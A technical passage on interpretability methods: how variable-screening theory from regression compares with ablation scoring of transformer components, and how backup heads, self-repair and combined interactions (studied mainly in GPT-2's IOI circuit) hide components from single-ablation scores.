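Condition F depends on the coefficients as well as the correlations, and Genovese and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no minimum coefficient size can guarantee it. If any two relevant variables are correlated, arbitrarily large coefficients can still give some relevant variable a score of exactly zero. For two variables with correlation *r*, the score of *x*₂ is *β*₂ + *rβ*₁, which is zero when *β*₂ = −*rβ*₁ and stays zero if both coefficients are multiplied by 1,000.

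They caution against reading this too pessimistically. The theorem shows that bad coefficients exist, but a given dataset may not have them. If none of the scores the researcher sees is zero, exact cancellation hasn't happened. However, ranking still fails when a relevant variable scores even slightly below an irrelevant one, and noise can make a true zero look like a small nonzero score.

The cancellation also requires unequal coefficients. If the correlation is 0.1, one coefficient has to be ten times the other. Kazemitabar, Amini and Talwalkar (2019) used this to obtain a more optimistic result in *On the support recovery of marginal regression*. They assume the largest relevant coefficient is at most *R* times the smallest, and derive a condition on the correlations under which marginal ranking works for all coefficients within that limit. For example, when the relevant variables correlate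 only in pairs, each of those correlations has to be smaller than 1/*R*.

Another defense is that cancellation would be a coincidence. Genovese and colleagues also treat the coefficients as random draws and ask when Condition F holds with high probability. An older worst-case guarantee requires every correlation to be at most roughly 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of relevant variables. With random coefficients of similar size, only the average of each variable's correlations has to be that small, so individual correlations can be considerably larger.

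Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis (2009), in *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models*, build a selection method on the same idea. They call a distribution partially faithful if every variable with a nonzero coefficient remains correlated with the outcome whichever other variables, if any, are adjusted for. This holds with probability one if the nonzero coefficients come from a continuous distribution and no variable is an exact combination of the others.

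Ranking variables one at a time fails in a constructed example where *x*₂ = *x*₁ + noise and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + noise. Here *x*₁ has a coefficient of 1, but it cancels out of *y* once *x*₂ is substituted in, so its effect appears only after adjusting for *x*₂.

Their PC-simple algorithm first discards every variable that has no marginal correlation with the outcome. It then discards any that become uncorrelated with the outcome after adjusting for one other remaining variable, then for two, and so on. If partial faithfulness holds and the true correlations are known, the algorithm keeps exactly the relevant variables. Its first step is marginal screening, so under these conditions marginal screening discards no relevant variables.

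### Comparison with the lasso

One might expect a method that fits all the variables together to succeed wherever marginal ranking does. The lasso is the best-known such method. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and the penalty sets many of them to zero. It has a requirement of its own, the irrepresentable condition:

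max |*C*_NS *C*_SS⁻¹ sgn(*β*_S)| ≤ 1,

where sgn(*β*_S) replaces each relevant coefficient with +1 or −1.

The condition concerns whether an irrelevant variable can replace relevant ones with a smaller total coefficient. Suppose the best approximation of an irrelevant *x*₃ is 0.9*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, and both relevant coefficients are positive. A coefficient of 1 on *x*₃ then has roughly the same effect as coefficients of 0.9 on *x*₁ and 0.8 on *x*₂, which total 1.7. Because the lasso penalizes coefficients by size, it will give *x*₃ a nonzero coefficient. Selecting exactly the relevant variables also requires *C*_SS to be invertible and the penalty to be small enough not to remove any of them.

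Genovese and colleagues compare the two conditions using relevant coefficients of (2, 1). The table shows two cases with those coefficients and one irrelevant variable, *x*₃.

| | Correlation of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is −0.5 | Correlation of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations of *x*₃ with *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.3 and 0 | −0.2 and 0.6 |
| Score of *x*₁ | 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 |
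| Score of *x*₂ | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 |
| Score of *x*₃ | 2 × 0.3 + 0 = 0.6 | 2 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Marginal ranking | Fails, since 0.6 > 0 | Succeeds, since 0.2 < 0.5 |
| Best approximation of *x*₃ | 0.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ | 0.57*x*₁ + 1.03*x*₂ |
| Lasso condition | Holds, since 0.6 < 1 | Fails, since 1.6 > 1 |

With a correlation of −0.5, *x*₂ is relevant but scores zero, and the irrelevant *x*₃ outranks it. The lasso still identifies the relevant pair, because *x*₃ is a poor substitute for it. The guarantee from Kazemitabar and colleagues ends at exactly this correlation, since one coefficient is twice the other and 1/*R* is 0.5.

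With a correlation of −0.75, marginal ranking works even though the guarantee doesn't apply. The contribution from *x*₁ to the score of *x*₂ now exceeds the coefficient of *x*₂, so the score has the wrong sign but is large enough for *x*₂ to be selected. The lasso fails because one unit of coefficient on *x*₃ can replace 1.6 units on the other variables, which lowers the penalty.

Neither condition implies the other, so fitting variables jointly is not always safer. Genovese and colleagues conclude that the lasso works for a wider range of coefficients, while marginal regression works better when the relevant variables are strongly correlated. Kazemitabar and colleagues find that such correlation harms marginal regression. These results are compatible because Genovese and colleagues hold the coefficients fixed, while Kazemitabar and colleagues require success for every set of coefficients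 within the limit *R*.

### From regression to ablation

A set of ablations can also be written as a regression, with each ablation as one observation. Erramilli (2026) writes it as *y* = *Ax* + *w* in *Mechanistic Tomography*. Each row of *A* records which components an experiment changes, *x* contains their effects, and *w* is whatever the additive prediction leaves out.

If the researcher ablates one component at a time, each row of *A* has a single 1 and the rest zeros. No two columns overlap, so the matrix that plays the role of *C* is diagonal. Each component's score is then its own effect alone, and Condition F holds whenever every relevant effect is nonzero. This choice of experiments removes the correlation problem. Even if two heads have strongly correlated activations across prompts, that alone doesn't add one head's effect to the other's ablation score. The correlation would affect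 the scores if the researcher ranked heads by how well their activations predict the output, without intervening.

The remaining term, *w*, includes interactions between components in a network, so it changes with the set of components that the researcher ablates, unlike the noise in textbook regression, which is assumed to be independent of the experimental design. More prompts reduce the sampling error in a single-component score but don't show how that component behaves when others are missing. Erramilli proves a version of this for small interventions. If two components have no first-order effect but affect the output in combination, gradients and first-order measurements of each one can't identify the combined term.

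In the interaction expansion that Gong and colleagues use, the conditional effect of component *i* after a researcher ablates a set *K* is *D*(*i*) plus the interactions that link *i* to *K*.

If every interaction is zero, the conditional effect of component *i* equals *D*(*i*) whatever else is missing. The effect of any joint ablation is then the sum of the ablated components' single scores. A component that scores zero doesn't matter in any combination, so ranking components one at a time finds the whole mechanism.

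If the interactions linking *i* to *K* sum to at most *g* in size, a component with a single score below *t* has a conditional effect below *t* + *g*. The researcher can therefore keep every component whose conditional effect could reach *T* by setting the threshold at *T* − *g*. For example, if *T* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 keeps all of these components.

A component below the threshold can therefore have a large conditional effect only if its interactions make up the difference. The backup head 9.0 has a single score of −0.02, so it could have a conditional effect of 0.5 only if interactions contributed the other 0.52. This guarantee resembles sure screening, but it follows from arithmetic and needs no assumptions about distributions or sample size. In practice, nobody knows *g* in advance, and measuring it takes the joint ablations that a one-at-a-time ranking is meant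 to avoid.

### What is only an analogy

The rest of the regression theory is a guide to what can go wrong, but its results are not about networks. One difference is that a regression model has true coefficients, which determine what "relevant" means, while a network does not. The researcher therefore has to define relevance, for example as having a conditional effect of at least 0.5 after ablating some set of components from a stated collection of sets.

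Condition F also loses its predictive content in transformers. A ranking still works only if the lowest relevant score exceeds the highest irrelevant one, but that is true of any ranking. In regression, the correlations and coefficients determine both scores, whereas no equally simple formula gives a head's ablation score in a transformer.

The argument from coincidence is the least safe to apply to networks. It assumes that regression coefficients behave like random draws, so one effect almost never exactly cancels another. But training produces a network's weights, and a backup can give another component a score near zero without any precise cancellation. In the OR toy model, component A has zero effect in one context but still matters in another, which partial faithfulness rules out for regression.

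Noise also has a different source. Without random sampling, an ablated network gives the same output every time it runs on a given prompt. The scores are uncertain because the researcher has tested only some of the possible prompts. This uncertainty resembles regression noise and shrinks as the researcher tests more prompts.

### How nearly additive real networks are

Whether single scores are enough therefore depends mostly on whether effects add up, which researchers can test. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablated many random sets of components, fitted one additive weight per component by regression, and used the weights to predict the results of ablating new sets.

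One experiment treated 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier, as components and disabled 5% of them at a time. Predictions from the fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one filter at a time. On a smaller classifier, weights fitted to data with 10% of the filters disabled gave a correlation of 0.74 when 10% were disabled and 0.68 when 15% were.

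An additive model can thus be a fair approximation even when single-component scores are poor estimates of its weights. A fitted weight reflects a filter's average effect when many other filters are missing, whereas a single-component score measures its effect in the intact model. If the filters didn't interact, the two would agree apart from estimation error. The approximation also misses a lot, since a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

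Erramilli found that whether an additive model is sufficient depends on the language-model task. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variance in a measure of refusal across held-out interventions, and adding terms for pairs of components didn't detectably improve it. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the additive model needed interaction terms. Of the three pairs of head groups Erramilli tested, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions most.

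Some prediction errors don't affect the ranking of components. In a small transformer that Erramilli trained on synthetic sequences, gradient-based estimates overstated the effects of large interventions and explained 81.8% of the variance in the results. Multiplying all the estimates by one common factor raised that to 96.0%. A common positive factor leaves the order of the components unchanged, so a researcher who wanted only the ranking would not have needed the correction. Interactions between components can change the order, and multiplying by a common factor can't correct that.

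### Checking noising against denoising

Noising and denoising give the same score when effects add, so comparing the two scores is a useful first check of whether they do. It needs no joint ablations and only one extra patched run per component and prompt.

It is best to compare the scores themselves as well as the two rankings. A large gap between a component's noising and denoising scores, like that of name mover 9.9, is clear evidence of interaction. Of the patterns from Heimersheim and Nanda, OR is more likely if denoising gives the higher score, and AND is more likely if noising does.

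Vaidvanathan and colleagues split the total change between the clean and corrupted prompts into three parts: what the component contributes on its own, what its bypass contributes on its own, and the interaction between them. The same clean, corrupted and two patched runs are enough to calculate all three, so a researcher can report what share of the change comes from interaction, say 3% or 60%.

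Agreement between noising and denoising is weaker evidence than disagreement, because it can also occur when interactions cancel out or when the corrupted prompt hardly changes the component.

### Checking the joint effect against the sum

A more direct check is to ablate several components together and compare the damage with the sum of their single effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) expresses the difference between a head H and an MLP M as a fraction:

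|*D*(H, M) − *D*(H) − *D*(M)| / (|*D*(H)| + |*D*(M)|).

For the two early MLPs in the Greater-Than task, this gives 0.216/0.891, or 24%. Keeping the sign, which the formula discards, helps to tell backups from components that depend on each other. For a perfect pair of backups, the most important case to detect, both single effects are zero and the fraction is undefined, so it also helps to report the numerator separately.

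The result depends on the output measure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, uses KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole output distribution changes. It divides the joint effect of a pair of heads by the sum of their single effects, and calls ratios above 1 synergistic and ratios below 1 redundant.

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction would have a ratio of about 2 even if their effects on the logits added perfectly, because doubling the shift quadruples the divergence. The ratio would be near 0 if they shifted the logits equally in opposite directions. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

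The choice of components to ablate matters most. If ablating only the selected set produces a joint effect equal to the sum of the individual effects, interactions within the set have little net effect, but the ranking may still have missed a backup. In the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers together with the eight backups and found 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects predict.

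A researcher without a list of backups can ablate the selected set alone, then together with a group of low-scoring components. If effects add, the extra damage should equal the sum of the low scorers' individual effects. If the extra damage is much larger, some of the rejected components matter once the selected ones are gone.

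## Backup components that single scores miss

A rejected component can start to matter once the selected ones are removed, because a model often has more than one way to produce the same output. Researchers call this redundancy, and they use the term self-repair when other components compensate for part of an ablation's effect. Self-repair can hide both the main component and its backup. The main component scores low because the backup compensates for its absence, and the backup scores low because it adds little while the main component is working. In the OR toy model, both score exactly zero.

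The first well-known example came from the IOI study in 2022, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads and found that other heads took over their function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of the effect to normalization, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a small number of neurons, and thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree, arguing that apparent repair is really a suppressor suppressing less.

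A low score doesn't prove that a component has a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* comes from one component and *f* is the response of a later one. If *f* is always −*x*, the later component cancels the first, and *y* is zero with or without the first component. The later component is a backup only if *f* is zero in the intact model and supplies the missing value when the first component is ablated, which also leaves *y* unchanged.

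### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proved that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their example has a main component, a backup B and an irrelevant component N. Let *q* be 1 while the main component is present and 0 after its removal, and define *b* the same way for B. The model's score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which doesn't depend on N.

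| Components ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| N | 1 |
| Main component | 1 |
| Main component and N | 1 |
| Main component and B | 0 |

In the intact model, B and N are equally active, and ablating either one changes nothing. The slope of the score with respect to *b* is 1 − *q*, which is also zero, so attribution patching can't separate them either. Any formula that uses only a component's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect therefore gives B and N the same value, even with more prompts of the same kind.

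Real backups are rarely this dormant, so single scores may contain some information about them. The proof also doesn't cover measures that relate one component to another, such as whether two heads tend to be active together.

### How CoAx scores a candidate

Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set, which is the part of the circuit that is already known, and CoAx ranks the other components by how much their effects grow after its removal. For one candidate and one prompt, the steps are:

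1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all possible next tokens.
2. Ablate the candidate alone and record how much each logit changes.
3. Compute the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Shifting every logit equally leaves the probabilities alone, and it adds nothing to this variance.
4. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits as a new baseline.
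5. Ablate the candidate as well, and compute the same weighted variance for the changes from the new baseline.
6. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 5.

The score is the average over prompts. A positive score means the candidate has a larger effect once the primary set is gone. The subtraction removes the importance the candidate already had. Without it, generally influential heads would rank at the top.

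By the interaction expansion, the change between steps 2 and 5 includes the candidate's interactions of every order with the primary set. The score isn't the sum of these interactions, because the variance involves squaring.

When the primary set is three name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, and CoAx needs 284 forward passes per prompt and no gradients. Running it on 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds on one GPU. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take about twice as many passes and would miss the higher-order interactions.

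### Results on the IOI circuit

The average logit difference on Gong and colleagues' prompts was 2.57. The table gives the drop after they set heads to zero.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks almost dispensable while the other is present, but removing the name movers raises the joint effect of the backups from 0.30 to 1.02. About half of the original logit difference remains after removing all 11 heads, so other components must also support the answer.

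Some of the compensation came from heads not listed as backups. When the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups to the logit difference rose by 1.11, and the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. A head that stops lowering the logit difference compensates as much as one that starts raising it, so the total compensation doesn't measure what the backups do.

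Gong and colleagues tested the ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, single ablation scored 0.603, and the best intact-model baseline, a gradient method, scored 0.665. Ranking by step 5 alone scored 0.758, so most of CoAx's improvement over the gradient method came from the subtraction.

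When only eight of 141 candidates count as correct, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place incorrect heads near the top. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking include four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include six. Dividing the two variances instead of subtracting them brought all eight into the top 20, but the ratio is unstable when a candidate's original effect is close to zero.

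The ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ranking's average AUC was about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

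The main test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, including three documented backups. On this list, CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation fell to 0.444.

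They also tested whether the top eight heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. They ablated the name movers and held those eight heads at their original outputs so that the heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. Adding the CoAx heads to the circuit cut its incompleteness, the gap between the circuit's response to losing the name movers and the full model's, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the top eight heads ranked by step 5 alone cut it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the right heads were found.

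Researchers can sometimes find candidates without ablation. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. But removing those heads along with the name movers matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the CoAx heads did.

### Tests on other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from six families. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and each method chose ten more heads to remove with them. Removing the heads CoAx chose did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across families.

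This is weaker evidence for backups than the IOI results, because removing a head that was already important in the intact model would also do damage. Single ablation chose more damaging heads than CoAx in three of the eight models, and the best gradient method had a slightly higher average than CoAx, at 6.9. The CoAx average also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B and falls to about 3.6 without it.

A separate test on GPT-2 small compared CoAx scores with how much each head repaired, across four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. CoAx looks useful for finding candidates to test further, but much less useful for predicting how much each one repairs.

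Its main practical limit is that the analyst must supply the primary set. A set chosen from single scores may be wrong, since self-repair lowers the main component's score too.

### A main component with a low score

This error is large for name mover 9.9. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figures, the head has a PIE of 2.575 and an INT of −2.281, so its noising score (NIE) is only 0.294. A researcher who used only noising would measure about a ninth of what the head can contribute.

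The documented backups' pairwise interactions with 9.9 explain little of this gap. Across all eight backups, they add up to about 0.32. Without higher-order interactions, ablating all the backups would raise the effect of 9.9 from 0.29 to about 0.61, still far below 2.575. A large negative INT therefore doesn't show that the known backups are responsible for it.

### Two kinds of backup in the IOI circuit

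Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured how ablating the three name movers together changes the effect of each documented backup. They replaced outputs with those from a three-name prompt. The interaction in the last column is positive when a head matters more without the name movers.

| Head | Resembles a name mover | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
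| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.04 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10, have almost no interaction with the name movers. They do similar work but don't do more of it when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 behaves much more like a backup in the usual sense, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. The largest change is in head 11.2, which hurts the answer in the intact model but helps it once the name movers are removed.

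The original selection rule may explain why the list is so mixed. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, but didn't require that effect to have grown, so a head that had always made a modest contribution could qualify. Similar behavior is therefore poor evidence that one head backs up another.

### Does the ablation method explain the disagreement?

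Both studies find substantial compensation, though they seem at first to disagree about whether these heads are backups. A few heads can produce the compensation while others on the list do nothing. Gong and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the group. Their joint effects imply an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72 between the name movers and the eight backups. The eight interactions in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' table sum to +1.06, and more than half of that comes from 11.2. The totals needn't match, because the prompts differ and the backups can interact with each other.

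Some differences between individual heads could still come from the ablation method. Gong and colleagues mostly replaced outputs with zero, Wang and colleagues with a mean, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues with outputs from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues put such replacements on a common scale, where +1 is a component's clean value, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint.

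Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Replacing its value with the mean, 2, is a dose of 0 on this scale, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −2. If another pair of statements gives values of 2.2 and 1.8, replacing with the mean is still a dose of 0, but replacing with zero is a dose of −10. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, the contributions of many later components changed roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1. Two ablation methods can therefore produce different amounts of apparent repair in the same model.

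The available comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement method affects the sizes of interactions more than which components interact. CoAx had an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 under four replacement methods, while single ablation ranged from 0.603 to 0.753. None of these four tests used three-name prompts, so they don't repeat the other study's conditions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that all six pair interactions among the early MLPs in the Greater-Than task kept their signs when the replacement was changed from a mean to another prompt's output.

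The output measure could matter more. CoAx counts changes to all tokens in either direction, whereas the table above reports only changes in the logit difference between two names. By Gong and colleagues' measure, less than 1% of each backup's effect concerned that difference, so a head could have a high CoAx score and almost no interaction in the logit difference. Settling the question for heads 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10 would require applying the same output measure to them under both ablation methods.

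### Repair in larger models

The amount of repair in GPT-2 small may also be a poor guide to other models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the IOI task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits.

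The smallest model compensated for the entire loss, mostly because suppressors became weaker. The largest compensated for about a quarter, leaving a drop of 0.38. This suggests that single scores for such heads may be less misleading in large models, although the evidence comes from one task and mainly one model family.

The largest model still had backup heads. In a second experiment, the direct loss was about 0.85 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the selected backup heads from responding, it fell by 0.88. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. If each of these heads contributes only a little, a threshold on individual conditional effects could miss most of them.

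### Overlapping features in a single-cell model

Not everything researchers call redundancy involves a backup. In March 2026, Kendiukhov traced the effects of all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity. Ablating the features one at a time produced 1,393,850 significant effects on features in three later layers. This map includes every active feature in the layer, but it contains only single ablations, so it can't reveal a dormant backup.

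The ratios of joint to summed effects mentioned earlier, 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, come from a separate experiment. It used eight sets of three related features, one from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, and measured their effects on later features in 200 cells. Kendiukhov describes the falling ratio as redundancy that increases with the number of features.

If the three features have equal effects of 1, the second ablation adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29, which is the opposite of the pattern that backups produce. Because each set spans three layers, the layer-11 feature may depend on the two earlier ones. The experiment also covers only eight sets, so it gives little evidence of how common backups are in the rest of the model.

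Rescoring components after a removal can lower their scores as well as raise them. A feature that adds nothing once two others are gone may still have been important in the intact model.

### Removing the top set and rescoring

A researcher can search for backups by repeatedly removing the components already found and rescoring the rest. The results depend heavily on the starting set. The top heads in the IOI noising ranking are mostly S-inhibition and induction heads. When Gong and colleagues used those groups as the primary set, the AUC for the backups was only 0.688 and 0.359.

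Denoising would have given a better starting set, since the top three heads in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' denoising ranking are the three name movers. This is only one circuit, but it suggests drawing the first set from both rankings and trying groups with different roles separately. The set doesn't need to be complete, because CoAx still had an AUC of 0.94 with only one name mover removed.

The procedure is then:

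1. Score every component in the intact model by noising and denoising, and choose a small starting set.
2. Ablate the set together and record the new logit difference.
3. Ablate each remaining component along with the set. The further drop is its conditional effect.
4. Compare this with the component's single effect, keeping the signs. Head 11.2 shows why: its effect shrinks in size from 0.36 to 0.24, but changes from harmful to helpful.
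5. Add the components whose conditional effects exceed the threshold and have clearly grown. To judge what counts as clear growth, repeat steps 2 and 3 with unrelated sets that do similar damage.
6. Return to step 2 with the larger set. The single effects can be reused, so each new round needs one run per remaining component and one for the set, on each prompt.

Adding a few components per round is safer than adding many, because mistakes carry over to later rounds. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered Gong and colleagues' AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Checking each addition on new prompts helps keep out heads that scored high by chance.

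The search can stop when no remaining component passes step 5 and ablating the set together with a large group of low-scoring components does about as much damage as their conditional effects predict. The group test is necessary because two backups can also compensate for each other. Once the main component is gone, removing either backup alone has no effect, so both score zero in step 3. If ablating the group does much more damage than predicted, the researcher can split it into smaller groups and test those.

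The search should also stop if the logit difference has fallen to about its level on corrupted prompts, since little of the behavior is then left to explain. Recording the round in which each component entered the set is useful because a component from a later round may be essential for disabling the behavior but contribute almost nothing to how the intact model produces it.

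## Components that matter only in combination

A backup component looks unimportant because another component is already doing the same job. Other components look unimportant because they contribute nothing unless certain others are active too. Removing one of these dependent components from the intact model usually reveals its importance, because everything it depends on is still in place, but adding one to a corrupted run usually doesn't.

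### Why restoring one link does nothing

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit contains a chain of components that matter only in combination. Previous-token heads provide input to induction heads, which detect the repeated "John" and pass this information to S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then shift the name movers' attention toward "Mary".

Suppose a researcher runs the corrupted three-name prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie and restores the clean output of induction head 5.5. The S-inhibition heads may pass the signal on, but the name movers can only copy names that are in the prompt, and neither "Mary" nor "John" is. The difference between those two names' logits therefore hardly changes. Restoring a previous-token head doesn't help either, because the induction heads can use its information about "John" only when that name appears again, which it never does in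 the corrupted prompt.

Restoring name mover 9.9 does work, because its saved output already favors "Mary". Denoising therefore identifies only the end of the chain, while noising also identifies the earlier components.

The early heads get low denoising scores because later heads combine their signal with the names, which the corruption removed. A chain alone wouldn't cause low scores, because if each head needed only the output of the one before it, restoring the first would restore all the rest.

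Faster methods have the same problem. Chen and colleagues built a small transformer in which two heads each output 1, and the last step subtracts 1 from their sum and sets any negative result to 0. The model outputs 1 when both heads are active and 0 when only one is. When both are off, the gradient is also 0, so a gradient estimate of denoising misses both heads. A greedy search that leaves each restored head in place finds only the one it tests last.

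### The early heads of the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used three-name prompts to score the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in both directions. The last column below is the sum of each head's pairwise interactions with the four S-inhibition heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising score (rank of 144) | Noising score (rank of 144) | Summed interactions with S-inhibition heads |
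|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | −0.14 (139) | 0.18 (14) | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | −0.01 (129) | 0.17 (16) | −0.18 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | −0.45 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | −0.01 (123) | 0.06 (26) | −0.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | −0.50 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | −1.01 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.00 (59) | 0.11 (22) | −0.22 |
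| 5.9 | Induction | 0.01 (32) | 0.38 (9) | −0.40 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.00 (52) | 0.44 (8) | −0.52 |

All nine heads in the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by denoising. A researcher who kept only the 26 heads with the highest denoising scores would miss the other eight, as well as S-inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising.

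These heads form 36 pairs with the S-inhibition heads. All 36 pairs have negative interactions, between −0.004 and −0.503, so each head in a pair matters less once the other is ablated. The strongest interaction is between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Ablating 8.6 cuts the effect of 5.5 from 1.08 to 0.58, and the other three S-inhibition heads may account for much of the remaining effect.

The last column supports this. For most of the nine heads, the summed interactions are about as large as the noising score but have the opposite sign. If there were no higher-order interactions, ablating all four S-inhibition heads would therefore leave most of the nine with almost no effect, as expected if their signal reached the answer almost entirely through S-inhibition. Head 5.8 fits less well, since its effect would fall from 0.11 to −0.12.

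Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. In their map of the IOI circuit, AND connections usually came from heads with different roles. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR connections almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

### How the corrupted prompt hides or reveals these heads

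These noising scores depend on the three-name prompt. The name swap described earlier leaves a repeated name in the corrupted prompt, so with that swap even noising does not detect any of the four induction heads.

Chen and colleagues use a third kind of corruption, which changes only the second "John" to "Alice". "Mary" and "John" both stay in the first half of the sentence, so the name movers can still copy them. Restoring an induction or S-inhibition head should therefore have a visible effect even in the corrupted run.

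However, patching with this prompt can't show what the previous-token heads do. They mark the token after the first "John", and GPT-2 processes each position using only the text up to that point. The two prompts are identical up to that token, so the heads' outputs there are too, and patching them at that position has no effect.

A researcher who suspects a mechanism with several steps therefore needs more than one corrupted prompt. Each step requires a prompt that changes its output. For denoising, that prompt must also preserve the other inputs that later steps need.

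### Components that both scores miss

Comparing noising with denoising can miss components that matter only in combination. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of A and B is active and at least one of C and D is active, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one component from a clean run leaves the score at 1, because the other component in its pair is still active. Restoring any one component in a fully corrupted run leaves the score at 0, because the other pair is still inactive.

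All four components therefore score zero in both directions, and INT is also zero. The combined effect appears only when the researcher changes two components at once. Removing A and B together lowers the score to 0, and restoring A and C together raises it to 1.

This structure is plausible, since Chen and colleagues' map shows interchangeable heads at successive steps of the IOI circuit. In GPT-2, though, these heads only partly substitute for one another, so noising still gives most of them clearly positive scores.

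### The three-way XOR

Changing two components at once can fail too. Aghilar and colleagues use the example of three-way XOR, in which three inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablating an input means replacing it with a coin flip.

Take the inputs 1, 0 and 0, for which the right output is 1:

| Inputs kept | Average output | Average squared error |
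|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Any one | ½ | ½ |
| Any two | ½ | ½ |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

If a coin flip replaces any one of the three inputs, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the other two inputs are. Restoring the first input to a fully ablated model therefore leaves accuracy at ½, and so does restoring the second. The interaction between two inputs, measured by restoring them, is ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. Accuracy rises to 1 only when the third input is also restored, and the three-way interaction is 1 − 3(½) + 3(½) − ½ = ½.

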